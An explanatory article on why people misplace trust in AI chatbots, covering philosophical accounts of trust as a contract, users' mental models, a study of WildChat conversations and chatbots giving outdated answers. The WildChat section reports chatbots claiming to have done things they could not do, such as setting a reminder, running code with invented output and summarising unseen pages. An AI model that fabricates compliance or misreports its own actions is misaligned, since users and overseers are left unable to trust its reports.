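# Misplaced trust from mismatched expectations of AI systems

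## What is the mismatch, and when is trust misplaced?

People count on AI systems to behave in certain ways, often without having been told that the systems will. Suppose a man asks a chatbot when his local pharmacy closes on a public holiday. The chatbot answers 6 p.m., but he arrives at five and finds the pharmacy closed. He had assumed that the chatbot checked the pharmacy's current hours, though nobody had told him whether it would. It had run no search and had generated the answer from patterns in text written a year or more earlier. His trust was misplaced, meaning that he trusted the system to do something he could not rely on it to do.

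A wasted drive is a small matter, but many people are in this man's position. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that ChatGPT alone had more than 700 million weekly users. Most of their messages ask for information or practical guidance, and 30% relate to paid work, where the same kind of mismatch has led lawyers to file court papers that cite invented cases.

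### Language models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text. It produces an answer piece by piece, each based on the text so far and on patterns learned in training. It does not look facts up in a table, so the same process can produce a correct closing time or an invented one, and both can read equally well. The training data also contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the training cutoff.

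A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model together with the interface and tools through which people converse with it. One such tool is retrieval, in which software fetches documents, for instance by web search, and adds them to the text the model works from. With retrieval, the chatbot might have found the pharmacy's holiday notice. Many chatbots retrieve documents for only some questions, so looked-up answers and answers from training can appear in the same chat window.

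An agent is a language model that takes actions for a user, such as editing files or sending email. The model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result to the model as text. If the agent finishes by reporting that it has sent a batch of invoices, the model generated that report too. The report is usually right if the sending worked, but writing it is a separate step from sending the invoices.

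### Trust in a contract

Judging when trust in such a system is misplaced requires an account of what people trust it to do. Several later papers build on the account in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), which starts from trust between people. One person trusts another if she believes that the other will act in her interest and accepts being vulnerable to what the other does. She is vulnerable if something bad could happen and she sees both that it would be bad and that it might happen. A loan officer who uses a model's credit score is vulnerable in this sense because a wrong score can lead to a default, but someone who already knows the answer is not. The paper therefore holds that experiments that merely ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

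People trust a system so that they can anticipate what it will do and plan around it. Jacovi and colleagues show that the usual expectation, that the system will be correct, is less clear than it sounds. Suppose two models judge loan applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed, and each model is right half the time. One guesses at random. The other is right about 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed ones (the figures are invented for illustration). A loan officer who knows this pattern can use the second model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest, but the first model is no use to her. So trust in a model's correctness depends on being able to tell the cases it handles well from those it handles badly, and an average score doesn't show this.

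They call the specific thing a person counts on a contract. Here, a contract is the behaviour a person counts on from a system in a given use, whether or not anyone has written it down. One system can be subject to many contracts, such as giving correct answers, keeping data private, and treating applicants of different races alike. A person may have good grounds for trusting it to meet one of these contracts but not another.

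A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she perceives it as able to do so and accepts vulnerability to its actions. Because trustworthiness is a property of the system and trust is an attitude of the person, either can exist without the other. People misuse a system when they trust it beyond its ability, and they leave a useful tool unused when they trust it too little.

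Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues take this to mean that if someone changed the system's ability to keep the contract, the person's trust would change too. They describe two ways that ability can produce trust. Intrinsic trust arises when the person understands how the system reaches its results and finds that the process matches her idea of sound reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust is based on the system's past behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, and it works only if the past cases resemble the ones to come. Most chatbot users probably depend on extrinsic trust, and their evidence is patchy because only answers that somebody checked count towards a track record.

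### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a contract in this account comes from philosophical work on trust between people. In 2014, the philosopher Katherine Hawley defined trusting someone with a task as believing that she is committed to it and relying on her to keep that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells one of Hawley's examples, in which a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers. You rely on her, but she hasn't let you down if she brings less one day. If the two of you had made a habit of eating together and had discussed the next day's menu, you could reasonably feel betrayed when she brought less, and expect an apology.

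The second version doesn't require an explicit agreement either. The commitments Hawley describes can be "implicit or explicit, weighty or trivial", and people can acquire them through a role without choosing them. The University of St Andrews' summary of this work, *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, gives the example of a best friend who never promised support in hard times but whose absence would still be a betrayal.

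The term "contractual trust" comes from Tallant (2017), *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, which uses it for trusting someone to do a particular thing, as opposed to trusting them in general. Tallant also found a fault in Hawley's definition of distrust as believing in someone's commitment without relying on it. Suppose Alice promises to water Ethel's plants, but Ethel gives the job to Alistair, who has been having a bad time and could use a reason to leave the house. Ethel believes in Alice's commitment and does not rely on it, so Hawley's definition wrongly implies that she distrusts Alice. Tallant instead says that distrust requires reservations about whether one could rely on the person, and that trust requires only the belief that one could if necessary. Similarly, someone who does his own taxes instead of using a chatbot because he likes doing them does not thereby distrust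 the chatbot, so usage figures are a poor measure of trust.

Hawley's account requires the truster to believe that the other party is committed. When Jacovi and colleagues adapted the idea for machines, they dropped this requirement. Their formal definition requires only that the person perceive the system as capable of keeping the contract and accept the risk. A person can therefore trust a system to keep a contract that nobody ever committed to, as the man outside the pharmacy did.

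### The contract that nobody stated

The paper's statements about whether a contract must be explicit appear to conflict. Its abstract describes trust that "some implicit or explicit contract will hold", but the paper later says, in bold type, that to discuss trust between people and AI "the contract must be explicit". The two statements are compatible if the second applies to researchers and developers, who cannot judge whether trust is warranted until they have named the behaviour in question, while the abstract describes the people doing the trusting. The paper's advice to developers fits that reading, because it asks them to make contracts explicit so that users do not assume one that the developer never meant to uphold.

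Later writers lean towards treating contracts as either explicit or tacit. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes them to be "explicit, predefined commitments", which the system's designers typically specify and then enforce when they retrain it. *Generative AI User Experience* (2026) describes learners' relationship with AI as a set of contracts about what to accept as knowledge and how to divide the thinking, and connects the metaphor with research on tacit expectations. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, falls between these positions. Shen wants people to define their contracts in measurable terms, but allows that a contract may be underspecified, in which case the person has to infer from other evidence how the system is likely to behave.

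The designers' reading works tolerably for a credit-scoring model, which has one task and a finite list of requirements, but badly for a chatbot, because people can type anything into it and each request has its own contract. The man with the pharmacy question counts on the answer being current. A student who asks for sources counts on the sources existing, and a woman who hands her inbox to an agent counts on it not deleting anything without asking. None of them would think to write this down. These are implicit contracts, which the user assumes and nobody has stated. The stated contract is what the provider has said the system will or will not do, in its terms, documentation, advertising or interface. An account limited to stated contracts would explain little about these three people, whose situation is ordinary.

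An implicit contract is not necessarily a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues call it "unwarranted trust" when a user assumes a contract that the developer does not consider upheld, but by their own causal definition the label need not always fit. Someone who has checked a program's unit conversions fifty times, found them right, and now uses them unchecked has an implicit contract supported by a decent track record. The trouble with leaving the contract unstated is that nobody may have compared the assumption with what the system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes a related weakness in Hawley's theory. It is unclear that we can predict much about how a trusted person will behave when their commitment is implicit, so the theory may not help us judge whether trusting them is reasonable.

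### Broken promises, assumptions and polish

The pharmacy story can be told in three ways, and they call for different verdicts.

Suppose first that the provider's help page says the chatbot searches the web for every question about opening hours, and the man has read it. In fact, the software skips the search for a large share of such questions, including his. His trust was misplaced because the system did not work as the provider said it did. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his trust was justified, because it rested on good evidence, but not well-grounded, because the party he trusted was not in fact trustworthy.

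If there were no help page and the provider had said nothing about searching, the man might still have assumed that the system would search, perhaps because a search engine would. His trust would be misplaced in the same way, because he would still be counting on a behaviour that the system could not reliably deliver. The difference would be whom he could complain to and on what grounds.

In the last version, the chatbot does search, and its opening hours are almost always right. The man arrives at five and buys his medicine. But he has never looked at a source or compared an answer with anything. He trusts the app because it looks expensive and writes well. His trust is not misplaced, because the system does what he counts on it to do, but it is still unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues use nearly the same example. A big budget tends to buy both a good model and a good interface, but the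 interface does not make the model accurate. They also cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. The man's trust does him no harm while the system works. But if the provider later drops the search tool to save money and leaves the interface unchanged, he will keep trusting the app and will again find the pharmacy closed when he arrives.

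Not every failure shows that trust was misplaced. If a system fulfills its contract 999 times in a thousand, a user who encounters the one failure was unlucky. Jacovi and colleagues judge trust in AI by what the system is capable of and what caused the trust, whereas sociologists, they note, judge trust between people by whether it ended in betrayal.

Other definitions would sort the cases differently. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, though writers often link it to a match between perceived and actual performance. By that standard, the admirer of the expensive-looking app trusts it appropriately, since he thinks it is good and it is. The causal standard is stricter. It seems better for products that their makers change every few months, because the next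 update can end the match between perceived and actual performance if nothing maintains it.

### A test for warranted trust

The causal definition has the advantage that researchers can turn it into an experiment. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring how much people trust the system, changing its real trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. An experimenter might make the model worse, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the original trust was warranted.

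To illustrate the test, suppose a group of people use a chatbot that answers 95% of their questions correctly, and they rate their trust in its accuracy at 8.1 out of 10. The experimenters then swap in a weaker model behind the same screen, and accuracy falls to 60%. After another period of use, the group rates its trust at 8.0. Trust barely changed despite the large drop in accuracy, so it depended little on accuracy. If the second rating had been 5, we could conclude that a good part of the original trust did depend on the system being right.

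There is no formula for how far the rating should fall, so the result is a matter of degree. Ratings drift, so a second group should keep using the 95% model. If their trust also falls to 8.0, the drop of a tenth of a point can't be attributed to the change in model. The experimenters must also change the ability that the contract is about. To test whether trust in up-to-date answers is warranted, for example, they should switch off the search tool rather than make the model worse at algebra. If a rating doesn't change, the users may have seen the errors and not cared, or they may have had no way to see them.

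The experiments by Jones and colleagues come close to running this test, and they bear on that last ambiguity. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had prompted the assistant to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never in the first four conversations, and used the fifth to measure its remaining influence. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the always-correct assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. So participants relied more on the more accurate assistant only when they were told the right answers. They were unlikely to work out those answers unaided, since students who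 tried the questions beforehand averaged 47%, which is about chance.

The design compares separate groups, whereas the proposed test would follow one group before and after a change. It also counts changed answers, which measures reliance (acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, however one feels about the system). Even so, the results suggest that a flat trust rating doesn't necessarily mean people are indifferent to errors.

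### Trust or mere reliance

Many philosophers would object to applying the word "trust" to AI at all. Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed, and much of the later literature accepts this distinction. An alarm clock that fails to ring annoys its owner but does not wrong her, because clocks make no commitments, and neither do chatbots. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group for AI ethics guidelines, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", according to *Keep Trusting*, which defends the idea.

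In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al makes the objection more specific. When we trust someone, we tell them "I'm counting on you", which gives a trustworthy person a further reason to act. A friend keeps a secret partly because you trusted her with it, but a viewer's trust does not improve YouTube's recommendations. Al concludes that we rely on AI systems and should reserve trust, and blame, for the people who develop and deploy them. The contrast is slightly less clear with a chatbot, since a user can type that she is counting on it and the words may alter the output, but this is still very different from a friend's sense of having been trusted.

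Jacovi and colleagues accept that an AI system has no intent of its own. They keep the word "trust" because people attribute intent to these systems anyway and can therefore feel betrayed by them, whereas nobody feels betrayed by a stool. They place the commitment with the developer, and one of their reasons for speaking of contracts is that the term implies the developer is obliged to carry out "a prior or expected agreement". Shen starts from the opposite position, treating AI strictly as a tool, but reaches a similar division by keeping the contract and handling trust in the people behind the tool as a separate problem. They therefore disagree less than it first appears. All of them can say that the man was wrong to count on a search, and none of them thinks that the software wronged him.

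What a developer owes when it has promised nothing remains unsettled. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, propose that an artefact's obligations come from its function, so a cancer detector is supposed to find ordinary tumours whatever its design documents contain. They show why the obligations can't simply be whatever its makers built it to do. If they were, a detector whose design left it unable to recognise the simplest tumours would be as trustworthy as one that finds them, because it would work exactly as designed.

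For narrow tools, this gives implicit contracts a firm basis. A patient is entitled to expect a tumour detector to detect tumours, even if nobody promised that it would. A chatbot's function is much harder to define, because people use the same product to look up opening hours, draft letters and pass the time. If its function is to give accurate current information, the man was entitled to his search, and the provider let him down. If its function is to produce helpful text, he expected more than it was meant to do. Providers define the function one way in their terms and disclaimers, but may suggest another in how they present and sell the product.

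## What do users assume a chatbot can do?

A chatbot's empty text box gives few clues about what the system can do, so people fill the gaps from what they already know. Psychologists call the result a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system operates and what it can do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) explain in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* that people start from prior knowledge and expectations and develop the model through use, and that it then guides how they act.

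Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in a project's .gitignore, and who may therefore accidentally send sensitive data to another company. A .gitignore file tells version-control software which files to leave out of a project's shared history, but it does not necessarily stop an agent from opening them. The programmer has assumed that a rule for one tool also applies to another, and many assumptions about chatbots seem to arise in the same way.

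### Search engines and databases

The most common assumption that users carry over from other technology is probably that a chatbot looks up its answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses their data. Asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt, 45% of respondents chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", and 21% chose following a script of prewritten responses. Another 6% thought that a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the correct answer, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing the correct answer and 44% the database.

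The wording may have lowered the score a little, since "guessing" is unflattering and could put off people who find the answers reliable. By 2025 many chatbots also searched the web for some questions, so respondents who had seen one do this had some reason to choose the look-up answer. Web search doesn't explain why a fifth of respondents thought chatbots follow a script. The belief that a chatbot looks up answers in a database matters because a database returns nothing when it has no record, so people who hold that belief have no reason to expect a fluent, specific answer when the system has no information.

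Interviews found a similar pattern among people who work closer to the technology. In *Building Appropriate Mental Models*, Brachman, Kunde and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people from one large international technology company to do four information-seeking tasks with Gent, a chatbot that breaks a problem into actions, gives a reason for each and cites its sources. According to the summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 of them talked about search and only 9 mentioned concepts such as large language models.

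Users of Gent commonly expected it to follow fixed rules, such as decision trees or database look-ups. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the study, reports that they also expected its answers to reflect what it had retrieved, not its training data. They were partly right, because Gent did consult outside sources, but they did not realize that a language model writes the answer after the search and can add things that no source contains.

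*Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) found that users of information-seeking dialogue systems held a variety of conflicting mental models, and that the accuracy of a user's model directly affected how well the interaction went. Adapting the system's behaviour to fit users' models made conversations more efficient and more often successful. Changing either the system or the user's expectations can therefore reduce a mismatch.

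### Friends and experts

People who turn to chatbots for emotional support often base their expectations on human relationships. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user traced his idea of ChatGPT as a friend to New York Times articles about people who talk to AI characters. Everyone he knew who used it then told him about their wonderful conversations. Another user compared AI to a search engine: "If Google can know a lot, then AI should know everything".

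Some users counted on the chatbot to listen to anything and stay on their side, and they noticed this assumption when it refused a request. One man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend was angry that a friend would limit what they could talk about. People can hold this expectation even when they describe the system correctly. Another participant saw the chatbot as a tool and knew that safety rules had caused the refusal, but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help during an online conflict.

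The professionals in the study worried that nobody has settled what the relationship between a user and a chatbot should be. Their own profession worked out the boundaries between clinician and patient over decades, partly in response to abuses, whereas a chatbot can act as doctor, romantic partner and financial adviser to the same person. Interviews with six users can show that such expectations exist and where some come from, but not how common they are.

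### The norms of conversation

Users also bring an assumption from ordinary conversation, that speakers cooperate. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that people understand one another partly by making this assumption. The norms he set out for cooperative speakers include not saying what they believe to be false and not saying things for which they lack adequate evidence.

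The second norm lets listeners learn something about a speaker's evidence from a plain statement. If a neighbour tells you that the pharmacy closes at six, you infer that she has been there or seen the sign, though she has mentioned neither. If she were unsure, she would probably say "I think".

Listeners usually infer that a person who states something plainly has checked it. A language model can make the same statement with no evidence, so a listener who draws that inference will wrongly believe the model checked. People make the same inference about reports of actions, because a person who says "I've read the article" normally has read it.

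It is hard to measure how far people apply this norm to chatbots, but some of their complaints fit it. In one transcript that O'Brien and colleagues collected, a user gave a chatbot a link to example code and got back code that did not match. The user asked, "where are you reading those code?" The question presupposes that the chatbot was reading something, but it had no access to the web and had made the code up.

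### One chat window, many systems

Users who correctly understand what one chatbot can do may still be wrong about the next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the model from the product that contains it. Two chatbots can use the same model and look almost the same on screen, even if only one can search the web.

Memory is a good example. Lin distinguishes three places where information can be stored: the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and then fixed; the text of the current conversation; and any separate store the product maintains. What a chatbot remembers about a user depends on which stores the product has and how it uses them. Some people believe that a chatbot remembers everything about them, and others that it remembers nothing, but neither belief is right in general.

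Abilities also vary by date and by price. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a tool for running Python code, first as an option that paying subscribers could switch on and later as a default. For a time, "ChatGPT can run my program" was true for only some users. Researchers studying false assumptions in real conversations therefore need to know exactly what the system could do, and outsiders lack this information for most commercial products.

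### Requests for abilities the chatbot lacked

O'Brien and colleagues found a collection of conversations, WildChat, for which they knew what the chatbot could do. It contains over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 with a free chatbot on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and applications. Users agreed to share their transcripts in return for access. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its public source code shows that it passed the model only the messages and a few settings. The chatbot could not open a web page, run a program, receive a file, produce a picture or recall an earlier session.

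The researchers started with 11,429 English-language conversations that included Python code. Language models flagged those in which a user might have assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked, and at least one researcher then read each flagged conversation. After the team removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained. In 450 of them, the team found at least one request that assumed the chatbot could do something it could not. They sorted these requests into eight types.

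| What the request presupposed | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Access to web pages or other online material | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" | 221 |
| Calculation, as by a calculator | "what is 9+10" | 85 |
| Running code | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 |
| Output other than text | "make an image of a horse with 3 heads" | 62 |
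| Memory of earlier sessions | "do you remember our last convo?" | 8 |
| Access to the user's own computer | "copy the code to my clipboard" | 7 |
| Knowledge of the latest software versions | "Migrate ths code to the latest openai api" | 6 |
| A command that clears the conversation | "clear" | 5 |

The counts add up to more than 450 because some conversations contained more than one type.

Several of the types suggest which tool the user had in mind. People who typed bare sums were treating the chatbot as a calculator, and those who typed "clear" on its own line seem to have been treating it as a command-line terminal, where that word wipes the screen. In all five "clear" conversations, the chatbot replied without explaining that it had no such command. In one, it replied "Understood!" and offered further help. All five users carried on, and some may have believed that the earlier exchange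 no longer affected the answers.

The web requests mattered more in practice. Users often pointed the chatbot to a library's documentation and asked it to write or check code based on that documentation. A programmer who thinks the code follows the current official documentation has a reason to check it less than code written from old training data.

The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened, which is a minimum because the automatic screening discarded an unknown number of true cases. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the team used a looser list of eleven types of misconception and found 50 conversations that seemed to show one.

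A request is only indirect evidence of what a user believes, so the researchers call their cases potential misconceptions. Someone who types "1+1" may be testing the system. A student who pastes in a whole assignment, including an instruction to attach a screenshot, may not have considered whether a chatbot can take one. The researchers marked 31% of the calculation conversations and 27% of those asking for non-text output as possible coursework.

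They also dropped types they could not agree on. For example, "Will this one work or no?" could mean that the user expects the chatbot to run the program or that the user wants an opinion. The eight remaining types leave clear traces in a transcript, so these counts would not include a subtler assumption, such as that the same question will always get the same answer.

The counts also don't describe the general public today. According to the WildChat paper, most of the dataset's users probably worked in or around information technology, and many current chatbots can do several things that the one in WildChat could not. The transcripts are more useful for seeing what happens when someone acts on a false assumption.

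### How the chatbot replied

O'Brien and colleagues found five kinds of reply, sometimes several in the same conversation. The clearest was an explicit refusal, such as the chatbot saying it could not browse the internet. The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for phrases like "I cannot" and "I don't have access to". They found at least one of these phrases in 138 of the 450 conversations (31%).

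The rate of explicit corrections depended heavily on the request. They appeared in 63% of the conversations about images and other non-text output, 36% of those about running code, 26% of those about calculation and 25% of those about web access. None appeared in the eleven conversations about the latest software versions or clearing the session. These figures are somewhat low because the search missed softer acknowledgements.

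The researchers did not count a picture request as a misconception if the user was happy with code that would draw the picture. Refusals are therefore over-represented among the picture requests they did count, which may explain part of the gap between pictures and web access. The rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because they also applied it to calculation and running code, where corrections were much rarer than for pictures. They suggest that the medium matters, because a system that can output only text can easily fake having read a web page but cannot fake a picture very well.

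Users often asked for a program to extract data from a particular web page, which requires knowing how the page labels its parts. The chatbot could not see the page, so it typically made up the labels, sometimes adding that the code might need adjusting to the site's structure. A programmer could easily mistake this warning for routine caution, since it doesn't reveal that the labels were made up.

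In other replies, the chatbot did a different task from the one requested. A user who asked for 56 to the power of 79, multiplied by 9,206, received a Python program to calculate it. The chatbot disclosed that it could not run Python only after the user asked what the result would be. Many people in this position kept asking for the number.

The chatbot also often attempted calculations and short programs without mentioning how it reached the result. One user pasted in what looked like a homework question about the effective temperature of the Earth. The chatbot worked through the steps and arrived at about 0.6 kelvin, less than a degree above absolute zero. The conventional answer is about 255 kelvin. The user went on to the next problem. Simple sums are poor tests because they usually come out right, and a correct answer to "9+10" looks the same whether a calculator or a language model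 produced it.

In the remaining pattern, which the researchers call fabricated compliance, the chatbot replied as if it had done something it could not do. One user asked it for a reminder to call a man in two days. The chatbot had no calendar and no way of sending a message later, but it replied that it had set a reminder for 2 p.m., a time the user had not mentioned, and added, "I will make sure to remind you at that time." Nothing in the conversation could show the user that this was false, and they would notice the missing reminder only if they remembered the call themselves.

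Other fabrications would have passed a quick check. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot replied with a program for testing the combinations and the program's supposed output, two sets of four numbers. Both sets add up to 389, so checking the addition would have reassured the user. But one set included a 6 and the other a 14, and neither number was on the user's list. In another conversation, the chatbot gave "key points" from a linked page, but they described a different method from the one on the page. Agents can misreport their work in much the same way.

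### Why an invention teaches the user nothing

A failed request can correct a user's mental model of a chatbot only if the user can tell that it failed. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that her chatbot can open links (these figures are invented). If it can, it will give her a sensible summary of a page 95% of the time. If it can't, it will say so a quarter of the time and otherwise invent a summary that looks just as sensible. She asks once and gets a sensible-looking summary. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should rise to 0.9 × 0.95 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75), or about 92%. Her reasoning is correct, but it has made her slightly more confident in a belief that may be false.

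Now suppose she is equally confident that it can draw. A chatbot that can draw will produce a picture 95% of the time when asked, and one that can't never will. After one failed request, her confidence should drop from 90% to 31%, and after a second, to about 2%.

The records in WildChat fit this account. O'Brien and colleagues treated each internet address as one user, which is an approximation because people share and change addresses. Of the 144 users who assumed the chatbot had web access, 26 (18%) did so in more than one conversation, and they accounted for nearly half of all the web-access conversations. The share of users who repeated the assumption was 10% for running code and 9% for calculation. The 62 conversations that asked for pictures or other non-text output all came from different users.

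The researchers offer a rival explanation. People who asked for a picture and didn't get one may have left, while people who received a convincing summary of a web page had a reason to come back. The records would then show who kept using the chatbot, not who had learned what it could do. The difference between the types persisted when the researchers allowed for how many conversations each user had held, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of this explanation. It does not rule out the possibility that users kept the chatbot for programming and went elsewhere for pictures, and the researchers conclude that their data cannot separate the two explanations. Under either one, people stopped relying on the chatbot for pictures, which it visibly could not produce, while some kept relying on it for web page summaries, which it could only fabricate.

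Users who see a chatbot fail may not learn what it cannot do, because they also have to trace the failure to the missing ability. One user gave the chatbot a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The chatbot could not open the file, so it guessed that the columns were named Month, Day and Hour and wrote a program that used them. The file had no such columns, and the program crashed. When the user reported the error, the chatbot advised them to make sure that the data had loaded correctly and that the columns existed, which directed them to look for a fault in the data instead of in the program.

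A chatbot may correctly refuse a request and then give in when the user persists. One user repeatedly asked to see a log file at a location that the chatbot had earlier made up as a placeholder. The chatbot first explained that it had no access to any such file, but after further requests it invented an example log file, along with a program for reading it and the program's supposed output. Other users also insisted after a refusal, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this may be rational, since someone who knows that the system makes things up has little reason to believe what it says about its own limits.

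Clear refusals have drawbacks too. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed felt ashamed the first time the chatbot bluntly refused to discuss something. She still came to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, because she could tell that the chatbot was refusing and that something she had written had triggered it. The gentle changes of subject looked like a continuation of the conversation, and she took longer to work out what was going on.

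Asking a chatbot what it can do is also unreliable, because it produces that answer by the same process as every other answer. One WildChat user gave links to two data files they wanted to compare. The chatbot asked for the files as attachments, but when the user asked how to attach them, it replied that it could not receive files.

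## Do users take old answers for current ones?

People who ask who runs a company, or how to call a function in a programming library, usually want the current answer. A chatbot can give them an outdated answer in the same words it would use for a current one. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, reports an example from late May 2025. Broadcasters in Finland and the Netherlands asked several chatbots "Who is the Pope?" ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

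The three answers seem to have gone wrong in different ways. Gemini cited no source, and its answer probably came straight from training. ChatGPT gave links, but one led to the Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which does not support the claim. Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and called him the current pope, but then gave the date of his death, so only its answer would have alerted a reader who had missed the news.

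### Where a model's knowledge stops

An answer from training is out of date if the facts have changed since the model's training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' cutoffs with 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered before the press reported them. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates when the scores fell abruptly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the default model in the free Gemini app when the broadcasters asked about the pope. Its scores last fell abruptly in June 2024, ten months before Francis died.

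In that benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions about events after the fall, yet the app named Francis without expressing uncertainty. The questions probably explain the difference. The benchmark asked, for example, about a shooting outside a New York hotel in December 2024, which the training data didn't cover, and its prompt told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. The training data does contain an answer to "Who is the Pope?", but it is outdated.

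A model's knowledge can also become sparse long before its official cutoff. Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4, but the model's average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for the following 22 months and 0.05 after December 2024. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes such gaps partly to web crawls, which contain many pages much older than the crawl, and partly to faulty removal of duplicates, which can leave several old versions of a page in the training set. People also keep writing about an event for years, so the training data is likely to contain less text about the last months before any cutoff.

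Asking a model for its cutoff does not help much. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year before the date that its maker, xAI, declares and the benchmark supports. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before the benchmark's estimate.

### Models that have learned the news

If a model's training data runs into 2026, it will include many mentions of Pope Leo XIV, but also twelve years of text in which Francis is pope. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested what happens when a model has learned both the old fact and the new one. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam cut its 63 provinces to 34, which changed the province of thousands of addresses. They asked 67 models which province various old addresses were in. Twenty of the models had learned about the reform, meaning that they named the right new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform.

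Without that reminder, 14 of the 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. Most of the wrong answers named only the old province and gave no sign that anything had changed, though some Claude models often named both provinces. When the question began with "as of" and a recent month and year, six of the 20 models got every address right.

The questions named districts that no longer exist, so the old province might be a fair answer. This explains some of the results. When Phan and Nguyen asked about places by their new names, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of answers. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

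The effect may be smaller for office holders. Phan and Nguyen cite a study of four open-weight models by Hossain and colleagues (2026). The models ranked the previous holder of a position above the newer one in 4–10% of the changes tested, even though they had learned of the newer one. A current model would probably name the right pope, since his election was so widely reported, but it might do worse with the new head of a regional hospital.

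Many chatbots receive today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Even with the date there, 10 of 12 models gave only the old province for 68–100% of addresses when reasoning was off, meaning that they answered without working through intermediate steps. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. These date experiments used 80 addresses and one run each, and the researchers added them after seeing their main results. They suggest that users can often get the newer answer by including the date in the question, but users who assume the answer will be current have no reason to do so.

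### When a chatbot searches

A web search could have corrected all the pope answers, but chatbots don't run one for every question. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), published by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), explains that live search uses computing resources and slows the reply. Companies therefore use automated routing to determine from the prompt and its context whether to search, and they don't disclose how it works.

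CJR's main case is the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro by US forces in January 2026. Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, which advertises real-time answers, also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. Two days later, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put Wired's question to ChatGPT again, and this time it searched and answered correctly.

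OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames an inconsistent decision about when to search. That is a reasonable inference from a single repeat, although OpenAI could also have adjusted the routing after the error became public. Perplexity's spokesperson gave a stranger explanation: its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it less computing power, which a user could not have known.

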